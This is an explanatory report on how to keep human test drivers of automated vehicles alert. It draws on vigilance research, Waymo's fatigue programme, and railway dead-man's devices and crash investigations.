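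A good driver should sometimes ignore a buzz sent to check that they are alert. Someone watching a child near a kerb should keep watching instead of pressing a button, and a bonus for fast responses would pay them to divide their attention. A company could send buzzes only on quiet stretches of road, and use the scores to decide when a driver needs a break instead of how much to pay them. It would also have to check that drivers who respond well to buzzes notice more failures.

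Gaze is easier to score continuously, but rewarding the share of time spent looking ahead would discourage mirror checks. A supervisor could instead review a few randomly chosen minutes from each shift and note whether the driver checked the mirrors, faced the pedestrians and moved their hands closer to the wheel before a difficult junction. This takes more staff time, but it assesses the job itself and works even when nothing has gone wrong.

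What a company rewards now may have little to do with watching, as the Tempe driver's performance award suggests.

### What the threat of dismissal can change

One developer told the Virginia Tech researchers who studied automated trucks that it fires anyone who uses a device while driving. Picking up a phone is a deliberate act that a camera can catch, so the threat of dismissal should work better against it than against most kinds of inattention. Uber's experience with a similar rule shows that the threat isn't enough if the company rarely checks.

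Suppose a driver uses a phone on one shift in five, or 46 shifts a year. If supervisors watch the full recording of one shift in 100, they have a 37% chance of catching that driver within a year. If they watch one in ten, the chance is 99%. Frequent checks would probably deter drivers more than a harsher penalty. An automatic alert can stop the phone use during the shift, before it causes a crash.

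Punishing drivers for fatigue is much riskier, because the employer often depends on them to report it. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) proposes a system to prevent, monitor and reduce fatigue during road tests. Its measures include reporting and real-time checks on vigilance, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022). Francesca Favaro, who leads Waymo's safety research, told Axios in *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) that cameras can help but technology alone isn't the solution.

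Drivers who expect to lose pay or be disciplined for admitting they are tired have a good reason to hide it and keep working. There is little direct evidence of how often test drivers do this. A company can remove the financial reason by paying drivers for the rest of the shift when they ask to stop, and it can handle fatigue reports separately from discipline for phone use. Some drivers would abuse this, but a few hours of unnecessary pay cost much less than a crash.

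Threats are least useful against mind wandering, which people often don't notice. A driver who fears dismissal may watch the road more steadily but be distracted by worry about losing the job. Asking drivers now and then how well they have been watching may be more useful. Robison and colleagues cite an experiment by Joel Warm and colleagues in which people's performance declined less over time if they rated it themselves, much as it did if they received objective feedback. The experiment used a simple reaction task, so a company would have to test the idea on its own drivers. Drivers would answer honestly only if a poor rating carried no penalty.

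## Does talking through the drive or another added task help?

Pay and supervision don't give test drivers any more to do between failures, but a company could add a task. In experiments, short conversations and other small tasks made people less sleepy, at least for a few minutes. There is much less evidence that such tasks help people notice hazards, and giving a continuous spoken commentary can slow their responses.

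### Talking through the drive

In commentary driving, drivers continuously describe aloud what they can see, what might happen and what they intend to do. Police forces and advanced driving courses teach it, and New Zealand requires it in the test for a full licence (Young, Crundall and Chapman, *Commentary driver training*, 2017).

A test driver approaching a junction might say, "Green light, slowing to 20. Cyclist on the left who could pull out. The car should stay behind him. If it hasn't slowed by the bus stop, I'll brake." An ordinary motorist wouldn't say what the car should do, but for a test driver this may be the most useful part, because it sets in advance when to act. It might have helped the drivers on the Swedish test track who saw the obstacle but waited for the car to act, though no published study appears to have tested this.

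A hazard call-out is shorter than talking through the whole drive. The driver says "cyclist left" or "van waiting" when something could become dangerous, and otherwise stays quiet. In a two-person crew, the second person can add anything the driver leaves out.

Learning from a commentary and giving one while watching for hazards have different effects. Several studies found that commentary training helps people spot hazards afterwards. Crundall, Andrews and colleagues found this with learner drivers in *Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator* (2010). Isler, Starkey and Williamson (2009) asked young drivers to name hazards in traffic videos while doing a tracking task that stood in for steering. Those who had watched videos with a commentary did much better than those who hadn't.

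In most of the video studies, however, the comparison group watched the same footage without sound. The trained group may have improved because the commentary made them look for hazards, which people can also do in silence. Young and colleagues tested this with 46 drivers, whose average age was 20. Everyone watched a 30-minute video and pressed a key at each hazard, but only half heard an expert's commentary. All the drivers then watched three sets of clips, with each set lasting about seven minutes and containing ten hazards. Half of each group gave their own commentary during the first two sets, and everyone was silent for the third.

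Among people who stayed silent throughout, those who had heard the expert caught more hazards in the first set of clips, but not in the second. Practice at speaking did not affect how well people did in the final, silent set.

Giving a commentary worsened the performance of people who had heard the expert first. They caught fewer hazards, took about 0.4 seconds longer to respond, and did not improve from the first set to the second. Part of the delay arises because the researchers scored each missed hazard as the slowest possible correct response. The groups were small, with 9 to 12 people in each.

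People who gave a commentary without first hearing the expert were no slower to respond than those who said nothing. Young and colleagues suspect that these speakers described the road but made fewer predictions about it. This would fit an earlier experiment, where people said aloud what they were looking at and responded to hazards as fast as usual. But nobody analysed what the speakers in the 2017 experiment said, so the explanation is still a guess. If it is right, test drivers face a trade-off, because their job depends on making the predictions that slow people down.

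Participants faced ten hazards in seven minutes, so they had little time to get bored. The experiment therefore shows how much giving a commentary hurts an alert person's performance, but not whether it would help a drowsy person in the second hour of a drive.

### Pointing and calling

Japanese railway workers use a more limited kind of commentary. At set moments, such as when a train passes a signal, they point at what they are checking and say its status aloud. According to CHISE's *Pointing and calling*, train drivers began calling out signals in the early 1900s and added pointing a few decades later. Subway staff in New York also use the method.

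Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested pointing and calling in 1994 with a simple task. IEEE EMBS reports that people who took no special precautions made 2.38 errors per 100 actions. CHISE reports that pointing and calling together reduced errors by almost 85%, which would leave about 0.4 per 100. Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996), in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*, also treat the method as a way to prevent errors, which is a different aim from keeping people awake.

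In Nippon.com's *Pointing and Calling*, a railway worker recalls nearly sending a train off a minute early, until the driver noticed. Railway staff know departure times and signals in advance, so they can check each one by pointing and calling. A test driver could do the same at junctions, pedestrian crossings and places where the prototype has failed before. Pointing and calling would help less with a failure on an ordinary stretch of road, where nothing prompts the driver to call.

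A driver whose mind has wandered may forget to call, or say "clear" out of habit without really looking. But a colleague or a microphone can detect a forgotten call, while a camera often can't detect a wandering mind. Test drivers would probably do better to leave out the pointing or lift only a finger, since their hands need to stay near the wheel.

### Conversation, quizzes and spoken messages

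In the most realistic recent experiment, *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 40 ordinary drivers in a prototype Level 3 car on a closed track in Australia. The drive lasted about 55 minutes. For the first half-hour, the drivers watched videos and took over three times. They then sat through seven identical three-minute laps with nothing to do.

On the sixth lap, a voice assistant running on a large language model talked to 25 of the drivers for two minutes, asking what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife near the track. The other 15 drivers had no conversation. The two groups had rated themselves about equally sleepy beforehand. Afterwards, the drivers who had talked were less sleepy than before, and significantly less sleepy than the others.

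The second rating came only about a minute after the conversation ended, so the benefit may have been brief. Some people went on yawning and blinking slowly, and a few said in interviews that the assistant made it harder to concentrate on the road. One driver touched the steering wheel when the assistant first spoke, apparently mistaking it for a takeover request. Cockram and colleagues didn't analyse how well people took over afterwards, or measure the alertness of the trained safety driver who sat beside each participant.

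Cockram and colleagues describe earlier simulator studies with similar results. In a study by Mahajan and colleagues, people who heard a recorded message every three minutes during a 30-minute automated drive were less sleepy than those who heard none, and none of the people who heard the messages had a microsleep. In a follow-up, people with the voice assistant were 39% more likely to take over successfully. There is little other evidence that talking improves more than how people feel. Bier and colleagues found that talking to a co-driver and answering trivia questions linked to the drive both delayed fatigue, but the quiz held people's interest better over time.

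Spoken information about the road may help too. Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024), in *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, tested 39 people in a driving simulator with almost no traffic. The car controlled its speed while they steered. They had to take back full control when a roadside sign warned of roadworks in their lane, ignore similar signs that didn't affect them, and respond when the car ahead braked. For part of the drive, a voice also read the signs aloud.

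The voice helped people deal with the signs, and they stayed more vigilant over the whole drive. The researchers measured this wider effect with EEG recordings made while people were responding to the car ahead and no message was playing. But these drivers were steering throughout, so they had more to do than a test driver does.

A prototype could announce what it has detected in a similar way. A test driver who saw a pedestrian but heard no announcement would have an early hint of a silent failure. But drivers might stop noticing constant announcements, or start waiting for them instead of looking, so a company would need to test the idea on a closed course first.

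Listening to something or making simple responses doesn't reliably keep people awake. In NASA's experiments, supervising automated driving made drivers sleepier than driving manually did, even when they had music to listen to and a button to press.

### Films and books

Watching a film keeps people awake better than watching the road. In *Distraction Becomes Engagement in Automated Driving*, Miller, Sun and colleagues asked 48 Stanford University students to ride in a simulated car for 40 minutes. The car drove itself for three periods of eight and a half minutes. Each student spent one period reading a book on a tablet, one watching a film and one supervising the car, in varying order. The researchers counted students as drowsy if they yawned at least twice or closed their eyes for more than five seconds.

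Miller and colleagues put the rate of drowsiness at 27% for supervising the car and 6% for reading or watching. The first figure seems too low, given their own counts. Of the 16 students who supervised in each period, 3 were drowsy in the first, 10 in the second and 13 in the third, or 54% overall. By the third period, the students had been in the simulator for only about half an hour.

Yet the supervisors, who were the drowsiest group, were also the quickest to take over. After the third period, they pressed the button to take control in 3.7 seconds on average, compared with about 4.7 seconds for the readers and film-watchers. The supervisors had nothing to put down and were already facing the road. When a car then cut in or a pedestrian stepped out, the groups avoided a collision about equally well.

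That last result is weak evidence about test driving, because the car gave everyone a five-second handover before the danger appeared. Miller and colleagues accept that this was enough time to put the tablet aside and that a sudden handover might go worse. A silent failure comes with no handover, and a driver who is awake but watching a screen can miss the danger, as happened in the Tempe crash.

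### Being awake and watching the road

An added task can raise a driver's arousal (how awake and ready to respond they are), but it also takes attention away from the road. Whether it helps depends on which effect is larger, and that changes with the traffic. Answering trivia questions for ten seconds is probably harmless on an empty motorway but could be dangerous at a busy junction.

The average response time can be misleading here. Suppose a driver's attention lapses 10% of the time, and each lapse would delay a response by four seconds. Lapses then add 0.4 seconds to the average response time, about as much as a live commentary added in the experiment by Young and colleagues. A commentary would have to prevent every lapse to keep the average from rising.

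But at 40 mph, a car travels 7 metres during a 0.4-second delay, and a driver who is watching can often still respond in time. During a four-second lapse in attention, it travels 72 metres. A commentary that prevented half of these lapses might therefore prevent crashes, even though it would make the driver slower to react on average. Nobody has measured how many lapses a commentary prevents, so this is only a reason to test it on long, dull drives.

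Brief tasks take less attention away from the road. A ten-second task every ten minutes takes up less than 2% of the drive, and the vehicle can postpone it when the road is busy. Questions about the road seem better than trivia because the driver has to look outside to answer them.

### What test companies do

*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* includes what the company calls supplemental engagement, which consists of small "interactive cognitive tasks" and an extra alert in case a driver has switched the automation off by accident. According to CleanTechnica, Waymo concluded from more than ten years of road operations that preventing and monitoring fatigue weren't enough without such measures. The tasks also help check whether drivers are alert, since a driver who fails to press a button may be falling asleep.

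The Waymo patent application *Systems And Methods For Detecting And Dynamically Mitigating Driver Fatigue* (Hutchings, Mercay and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that checks on drivers who haven't interacted with it for a set time or distance, for example 20 minutes or 10 miles. A voice asks the driver to press a particular button. A driver who presses the wrong one, or doesn't respond within about ten seconds, gets a second request. If the driver fails again, the system can alert a dispatcher, who may contact the driver or look at live video.

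With those limits, a driver who had no other reason to interact would get about 13 requests in two hours at 65 mph, but about six at 25 mph. The system can also delay a request until the vehicle has cleared a junction, or send one shortly before a difficult stretch to make the driver more alert. Drivers who make mistakes get more frequent requests.

Drivers can press a volume button without looking at the road. A later Waymo patent, *Testing situational awareness of drivers tasked with monitoring a vehicle* (Hutchings, van der Lowe and Starostenko, 2024), addresses this weakness with a system that asks a possibly distracted test driver a question based on what is happening around the vehicle. Both patents only describe designs, so neither is evidence that the tasks help drivers catch failures.

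Truck developers interviewed by VTTI permit ordinary conversation, although AVSC discourages it. Research gives some support for permitting it. Young and colleagues note that talking on a phone is a known distraction, but that talking to a passenger doesn't always make people drive worse. A passenger can see when the road gets difficult and stop talking. A reasonable rule would allow conversation on quiet roads but only hazard call-outs near junctions and roadworks.

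No published study appears to have tested commentary, call-outs, conversation or button tasks on working test drivers over a full shift. A company that already uses such tasks could test them by assigning them to randomly chosen stints and comparing how well drivers watch the road late in stints with and without them.

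## How much do breaks, rotation and shift limits restore?

Unlike an added task, a break lets a test driver stop watching altogether. In the laboratory, less than two minutes of rest can restore people's ability to spot signals, but the benefit of a break may last only about half an hour. Breaks also help much less when a driver is short of sleep or working at 3 a.m.

### What two minutes of rest restores

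Participants in Mackworth's clock-watching experiment recovered completely when they rested for half an hour after each half-hour of watching. However, they spend half the shift resting on that schedule. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* treats the best way to arrange breaks as an open question.

*Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) tested much shorter breaks on students in New Zealand. A small black oval flashed on a screen every 1.2 seconds, and students pressed a key only when it appeared 25 mm from the centre instead of the usual 20 mm. The task was demanding enough for performance to fall within five minutes.

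In the larger of two experiments, 521 students watched for about three and a half minutes, spent 1.76 minutes on one of five activities, and then watched for another 1.76 minutes. The table shows their sensitivity just before and just after the activity, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Activity | Before | After | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | −12 ms |
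| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882* | +4 ms* |
| Watching for a letter | 0.867 | 0.871* | +25 ms |
| Remembering where dots were | 0.863 | 0.853* | +18 ms |
| Carrying on | 0.874 | 0.831 | +41 ms |

*Not a statistically significant change.

Only rest significantly improved detection. Sensitivity had averaged 0.900 across all groups at the start, so the students who rested returned to about their starting level. Their speed recovered much less. The average response time had risen from 505 to 554 milliseconds before the interruption, and rest reversed only about a quarter of that increase.

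Helton and Russell see this as evidence that watching uses up mental resources. They predicted that rest would help most, followed by the letter-memory task, which has least in common with the main task, and that carrying on would help least. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders fit this prediction, and the results for both accuracy and speed matched it. But most people would expect rest to come first and carrying on last, whatever they thought about mental resources. That leaves six possible orders for the other three activities, two of which fit the prediction, so a guess would be right one time in three.

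The students who rested saw a countdown to the end of their break. Helton and Russell point out that a break of unknown length can itself become a vigilance task, because people have to stay ready for the task to restart. A test driver who sits in a parked vehicle waiting for a dispatcher to call may get less rest than scheduled.

### Can a brief diversion do as well?

The University of Illinois' *Give Me a Break* (2011) reports a more optimistic finding. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras divided 84 people into four groups for a repetitive computer task that lasted about an hour. Performance fell in every group except the one that twice left the task briefly to respond to some digits.

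Lleras thinks the mind stops registering a goal that never changes, much as it stops noticing a constant sight. According to the University of Illinois, he and Ariga proposed that briefly dropping a goal and then returning to it keeps people focused. If that worked on the road, a few seconds' diversion each hour might be enough to keep a test driver focused.

Later results are less encouraging. Helton and Russell (2012) disputed the claim in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*. In the smaller of their 2015 experiments, with 266 students, those who switched to watching for a letter lost as much sensitivity as those who carried on. In the larger one, all three diversions seemed to stop the decline, but none significantly reversed it.

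Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016) reported in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* that both rest and switching to a different, demanding task had benefits. Helton and Russell (2017) still favored rest in *Rest Is Still Best*. *Sustaining student concentration* tested micro-breaks in a real classroom and found that performance fell in every group, starting after the first five minutes.

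The original experiment had only about 21 people in each group, so its finding of no decline at all may be partly due to chance. A change of task probably slows the decline for a while, but a company that wants drivers to recover should still let them stop watching.

### How long and how often

A ten-minute break seems to be long enough to restore performance. According to the review *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, experiments on short breaks typically use 3 to 10 minutes. *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task* used a 12-minute break, citing earlier studies in which about 10 minutes had restored performance. Its participants still weren't keen to continue after the break, with a median motivation of 3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

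Much of this research uses fast tests that require constant responses, because they give precise measurements. According to the review, tests with rare signals are less reliable because people respond so seldom. As a result, researchers know least about recovery in tasks with rare signals, which are the most similar to test driving.

The timing of breaks may matter more than their length. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of controllers' schedules, cites two studies by Tucker and colleagues in which a break improved attention only for the first half-hour back at work. AVSC's baseline for test drivers is a 15-minute break every two hours. If the benefit is as brief for test drivers, these breaks are long enough but too far apart, because the benefit is gone for most of each stint.

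A worked example shows how much the spacing could matter. Suppose a test driver misses 5% of failures when fresh. The miss rate climbs steadily to 15% over the first half-hour and then stays there, which is roughly how Mackworth's observers declined. Over four hours of watching without a break, the average miss rate is

(0.5 × 10% + 3.5 × 15%) / 4 = 14.4%

Now suppose the driver takes a ten-minute break after each hour of watching and recovers completely every time. The average becomes

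0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 15% = 12.5%

For every 100 failures, the hourly breaks would prevent only about two misses, because most of the decline happens well before each break. They would help much more if the driver got worse slowly. The last column of the table assumes that the miss rate starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with every hour of watching:

| Break after every | Fast early decline | Slow, steady decline |
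|---|---|---|
| No break in 4 hours | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| 2 hours | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| 1 hour | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 30 minutes | 10.0% | 6.3% |

A company can't choose the right interval without knowing which pattern its drivers follow. The table is also optimistic, because real breaks may not restore people completely.

No schedule can bring the average miss rate below the 5% that the driver misses when fresh, and lack of sleep raises that minimum. If a bad night adds five percentage points to the miss rate throughout the shift, and breaks don't remove them, a driver with the fast early decline who stops every hour misses 17.5%, which is more than a well-rested driver who never stops would miss.

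### Rotation at airports, radar desks and pools

Some employers move people between tasks as well as giving them breaks. Right Attitudes (2020), a personal blog, reports that US airport screeners rotate between X-ray screens, bag searches, document checks and pat-downs, and sometimes rest for 30 minutes every two or three hours. Under European Union rules, when bags arrive in an uninterrupted flow, screeners shouldn't normally look at X-ray images of cabin baggage for more than 20 minutes at a time, and must then spend at least 10 minutes away from the images.

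A screener who leaves the X-ray machine to search bags stops watching for rare signals and starts a more active job. Lifeguards often rotate too, but a lifeguard who moves from one chair to another is still watching water. The students who switched from ovals to letters also went from one watching task to another, and they gained little. The walk and the new view may help a lifeguard somewhat, but there is little direct evidence on whether rotation prevents missed drownings.

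*Rostering in Air Traffic Control* concludes that controllers need a break after every two hours of continuous work. It finds conflicting evidence on how long breaks should be, and recommends fitting them to the work. The experienced controllers in the radar study slowed down before their two hours were up, so a two-hour limit doesn't guarantee steady performance.

The Oxfordshire bus drivers swapped seats every hour or two, which a two-person crew can do without ending the test run. But a partner who watches the road between turns has a good idea of what the traffic and the prototype have been doing but hasn't had much rest, while one who has rested properly needs time to catch up, like Bainbridge's plant operators. A crew could deal with this by stopping for a real break and then having the new driver start with a few minutes of manual driving.

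### Sleep, the clock and the length of the shift

A break resets a driver's time on task but doesn't make up for lost sleep. A driver who is short of sleep can become sleepy once they start supervising, as in NASA's experiments. Coffee or a walk may hide that sleepiness for a while, but only sleep removes it, so *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* recommends breaks long enough for a nap when controllers work at night.

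The body clock also lowers alertness in the early morning, even in people who have slept. Night workers often sleep badly during the day, so they may start a shift already tired. Both effects may help explain why the midnight shift was hardest for the military radar operators described earlier. Ordinary drivers' crash rates on city streets peak between midnight and 4 a.m., though alcohol and speed probably account for part of that peak.

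Folkard and Tucker's 2003 review, *Shift work, safety and productivity*, put the risk of an accident or injury about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. In the twelfth hour of a shift, the risk was roughly double the average for the first eight hours. Most of these accidents happened in industrial jobs, so the figures don't directly apply to missed hazards on the road. They do suggest that a driver who takes a break in hour ten will still be less safe than in hour one.

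Trucking research supports breaks within a shift. Blanco and colleagues at Virginia Tech recorded truck drivers on normal deliveries and reported in 2011 that there were fewer crashes, near-crashes and other risky events in the hour after a break. As in the coaching trials, the study counted drivers' own mistakes, not how often they missed a machine's mistakes.

US rules allow freight truck drivers to drive for up to 11 hours after 10 hours off duty. AVSC refers companies to limits like this one, but the rule was written for drivers who stay involved by steering and braking. A company could comply with it and still ask a test driver to watch an almost faultless prototype for far longer than anyone has tested. Time awake before work also adds to fatigue, even when the shift is short. Someone who gets up at 6 a.m. and starts an eight-hour shift at 4 p.m. will have been awake for 18 hours by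 the end.

### Asleep on a California motorway

Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* summarises an investigation by the news site The Information into a June 2018 crash in Mountain View, California. A test driver was alone in a Waymo minivan on a motorway and, according to people who said they had seen the video, appeared to doze off after about an hour on the road. The driver's foot then touched the accelerator, which switched off the automation.

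TaxiPoint's *Waymo's autonomous vehicle crashed after it's human backup driver fell asleep* (2018) describes a crash in which the driver didn't respond to a bell signalling the change to manual mode or to a second alert, and the minivan drifted into the central barrier. Nobody was hurt, but a tyre and the bumper were damaged. Waymo's short report to California regulators said the driver had disengaged the automation and let the vehicle drift. The parts of the report that Jalopnik quotes don't mention sleep.

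A break every two hours would have come an hour too late to help this driver. The crash happened only because the driver's foot moved during sleep. Otherwise, the automation would probably have kept the minivan in its lane, and the public would not have heard that the driver fell asleep. Crash reports therefore can't show how often test drivers fall asleep.

Waymo had recently cut its crews from two people to one, as Uber had before the Tempe crash. Jalopnik reports that the minivan did not actively monitor the driver's alertness. At a meeting after the crash, someone raised the concern that contract drivers spent too long on the road, and was told that the drivers could stop whenever they needed to.

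That freedom may not have meant much. Bosnjak reports in *Newly reported Waymo crash shows ‘a huge risk’ of human error* that most of the drivers were contractors who earned $20 to $25 an hour and had little financial reason to take breaks during their 35-hour weeks. Managers had instructions not to judge them on mileage, so the pressure to skip breaks seems to have come from pay. A company can relieve that pressure by scheduling breaks and paying for them.

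After the crash, Waymo put two drivers in the vehicle for all testing at night, with the second monitoring the first. This is a sensible response to sleepiness, although both drivers are working at hours when the body is inclined to sleep. In December 2018 the company also filed the patent application by Hutchings and colleagues for a system that checks on drivers by giving them small tasks. The system could sound an alarm to wake a sleeping driver, vibrate the seat and, if fatigue is severe, pull the vehicle over. It could also vary how often it gives tasks according to the time of day or how soon the next break is due.

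### Waymo's fatigue programme

By 2020 the company had a formal programme, which experts at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had reviewed and helped refine. Waymo (2020), a general safety report, describes how it worked during a shift. Drivers took a reaction test when they arrived, with signals at unpredictable moments. In the vehicle, a monitoring system set off alerts if they closed their eyes or looked away from the road. A follow-up sound after each switch to manual mode was used to check that the driver had intended to switch, which addresses part of what went wrong in 2018.

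Drivers' schedules included several breaks, and drivers filled in a fatigue survey at the end of each one. Their answers could lead to a suggestion that they rest longer. The timing of the survey helps show whether a break has worked before the driver goes back on the road.

*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) set out a broader scheme. CleanTechnica describes its five elements:

- **Continued education** teaches drivers how sleep and daily habits affect them, how to recognise fatigue, and what to do about it.
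- **Awareness and reporting** relies on regular surveys, which drivers complete on their own devices. Supervisors can respond with a break or some physical activity, and aren't supposed to use the answers to judge performance.
- **Real-time vigilance assessment** uses the monitoring system, which can sound a tone, vibrate the seat, flash a light and send live video to a person elsewhere.
- **Supplemental engagement** consists of the small tasks and the follow-up alert already described.
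- **Adaptive scheduling** covers shift times, time off and breaks. Drivers who are too tired to supervise a vehicle can do other work that day.

Reporting is partly voluntary and partly mandatory, according to Freethink's *On the road to autonomous cars, driver fatigue will be a problem*. Waymo's Francesca Favaro told Axios that drivers should assess themselves before, during and after a shift.

The scheme fits the research well in treating sleep loss and time on task as separate problems. Education, the arrival test and giving tired drivers other work are meant to keep people from supervising on days when they shouldn't, while breaks and small tasks are meant to reduce the effects of a long watch. Waymo treats fast, accurate reactions on the arrival test as a sign that a driver is well rested, but sleepiness may appear only once the driver is supervising. Surveys depend on drivers noticing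 their own fatigue and being willing to admit it.

Waymo presents the framework as a proposal based on existing research, industry practice and its own experience. The company doesn't appear to have published any results since, so outsiders can't tell whether drivers fall asleep less often under the programme, how often its alerts are right, or whether the breaks help drivers catch more failures. Waymo should already have much of the data needed to find out. It could start by comparing eye-closure alerts in the half-hour before and after each break, separately for day and night shifts.

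## What do railways show about keeping professional drivers alert?

Train drivers are trained, paid and supervised, and many spend hours alone in a cab where little happens. For about a century, railways have fitted devices to protect passengers if a driver collapses, falls asleep or stops paying attention. Some make drivers show that they are awake, but drivers can respond out of habit or while nearly asleep. Systems that brake the train regardless of what the driver does are more dependable. Companies testing self-driving vehicles can copy part of this approach, although a hazard on the road comes with far less warning than a red signal.

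### Holding down a handle or pedal

A dead-man's handle or pedal is a control that the driver must hold in position while the train moves. If the driver releases it, the power cuts out and the brakes come on. The device responds only to the control's position, so it can fail if an unconscious driver's weight holds the control in place.

That happened near Waterfall, south of Sydney, on 31 January 2003, when a train driver had a heart attack. According to an account of the official inquiry on Research Data Australia, the pedal stayed in the set position when he collapsed, and the emergency brakes never came on. The train entered a curve too fast and overturned, killing seven people. *NSW State Rail failed to manage safety* (Rail Express, 2004) reports that the inquiry also blamed the railway's medical standards. The campaigning weekly Green Left wrote in *Labor looks for scapegoats for rail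 disaster* that the authorities had known about the pedal's flaw since 1988.

The train also had a guard, who had access to an emergency brake but didn't stop the train. *The Waterfall train accident* (McIntosh and Edkins, 2007) lists among the causes the working culture of drivers and guards, poor communication between them, fatigue management, and the pedal's design. A second person in a test vehicle could fail in the same way unless the company makes clear that they should watch the driver and are free to intervene.

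A tram driver in Croydon, south London, may have fallen asleep before his tram overturned on a bend early on 9 November 2016. The tram took the bend at 73 km/h, where the limit was 20 km/h, according to the news site RailUK. The safety magazine SHP reports that seven of the 69 passengers died and 61 were injured.

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) concluded in *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon, 9 November 2016* (2017) that the driver had probably lost awareness on a stretch where he had little to do, possibly because of a microsleep, RAIB's term for any unintended sleep of up to a few minutes. This one may have lasted as long as 49 seconds, according to STV News' *Croydon tram crash driver may have had 'microsleep'*. A tram travelling at 73 km/h covers almost a kilometre in that time, and no device on board stopped this tram.

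When the driver came round, he thought at first that the tram was going in the opposite direction. A test driver woken by an alarm may also be confused about the road for several seconds. RAIB linked the possible microsleep to fatigue but not to the driver's shift pattern, so stricter limits on working hours might not have prevented the crash.

### Answering a prompt

A vigilance device makes the driver do something at intervals. Typically, a light or tone comes on when the driver hasn't touched the controls for about a minute. The driver then has a few seconds to press a button, or to release the pedal and press it again, before the brakes come on. A slumped leg can't respond to the signal, so the device addresses the weakness that the Waterfall accident exposed.

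The device is less useful against drowsiness. The movement is simple and the timing is regular, so drivers can learn to respond without thinking. German researchers in the 1980s judged their country's version an inefficient check on vigilance.

Long lapses can also fit between the prompts. Suppose a prompt comes every 60 seconds and the driver has 5 seconds to respond. If a lapse of *L* seconds starts at a random moment, the chance that it makes the driver miss the deadline is

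(*L* − 5) / 60

for any lapse between 5 and 65 seconds long. The table also gives the distance a vehicle travels during the lapse at 40 mph:

| Length of lapse | Chance that the brakes come on | Distance at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0% | 72 m |
| 10 s | 8% | 179 m |
| 30 s | 42% | 536 m |
| 49 s | 73% | 876 m |

These chances assume that drivers never respond out of habit during a lapse, so the real chances would be lower. But the tone may wake a dozing driver, a benefit the table leaves out.

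A shorter interval would catch more lapses, but a prompt every 10 seconds would require 720 responses in a two-hour stint. Drivers would probably make most of them automatically, and each would take a little attention from the road.

### Acknowledging a warning

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) links its prompts to the signals. According to The Nightly's *Bedford train crash*, magnets on the track trigger a sound in the cab, and the brakes come on if the driver doesn't acknowledge a warning. A green signal produces a bell-like sound that needs no response. A yellow signal, which means prepare to stop, produces the same horn as a red one.

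On a busy line, a driver may meet one yellow signal after another, press the button each time to acknowledge the horn of the Automatic Warning System (AWS), and correctly carry on. The driver should also press the button at a red signal, but must then stop the train, because AWS will no longer do it. A driver who presses the button out of habit has cancelled the only automatic braking that AWS provides.

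RAIB is still investigating a crash that involved an AWS warning. On 19 June 2026, a passenger train from Corby ran into the back of a stationary train at Elstow, near Bedford. Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* gives the findings so far. The Corby train passed a red signal at about 58 mph while accelerating. Its driver first braked about 10 seconds before the collision, at 76 mph, and the train was still travelling at around 50 mph when it hit. The driver died, and more than 160 of the roughly 257 people on the two trains were injured.

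*RAIB says East Midlands train hit 76mph after Bedford Train Crash warning* (Turner, 2026) reports that the driver had acknowledged the automatic warning. RAIB hasn't yet established why he passed the signal or whether the equipment on his nearly new train worked properly, so we can't conclude that he pressed the button out of habit. But if Turner's account is right, the train accelerated further after he acknowledged the warning, and AWS could not prevent it.

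### Counting missed red signals

A signal passed at danger, or SPAD, occurs when a train passes a stop signal without permission. SPADs are not always caused by a lapse of attention. Drivers may misread the signal, look at one for another track, expect it to change before they arrive, or brake too late, but sometimes a driver brakes and the train slides. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) attributes an overrun in Wales to slippery rails, failed sanding equipment and the train's approach speed.

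Britain had 306 signals passed at danger (SPADs) in 2024–25, 6% more than the year before, according to the rail union RMT's summary, *ORR, RAIB, RSSB Annual Health and Safety Reports 2024/25*. The regulator, ORR, has also reported a continuing rise, although the number of high-risk events stayed fairly stable. It wants train companies to record the causes more consistently.

The miss rate is the number of SPADs divided by the number of red signals that drivers approached. Those approaches are hard to count because many signals change while the train is still slowing down. Drivers would pass about one red signal in 33,000 if they approached 10 million a year, or about one in 3,300 if they approached one million.

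Railways have no reliable rate for their drivers' misses, but they still know more about them than test companies know about theirs. Signalling equipment can detect a train that has passed a red signal, even when there is nothing for the train to hit. A test driver who misses a hazard that then clears on its own leaves no such record.

### Too little to do in the cab

Sleepiness seems to be common on the railway. RMT cites a survey in which 47% of respondents said they had to make an effort to stay awake at least once a week. People who struggle with fatigue may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

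Boredom may itself impair drivers' performance. Dunn and Williamson (2012), in *Driving monotonous routes in a train simulator*, compared a scenario that demanded little thought with one that demanded more. In *Monotony*, which describes this line of research, they report that even a fairly small increase in mental demand protected performance for more than two hours of very monotonous simulated driving.

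Two hours is also AVSC's baseline for a test driver's stint, so this result is more relevant than experiments that tested a few minutes of conversation. However, the people in the simulator were driving the train, and the extra demand was part of controlling it. A test driver has no control task to make harder, so a company would have to add demand to the watching, as Japanese railways do with pointing and calling. The simulator result doesn't show that this would work as well.

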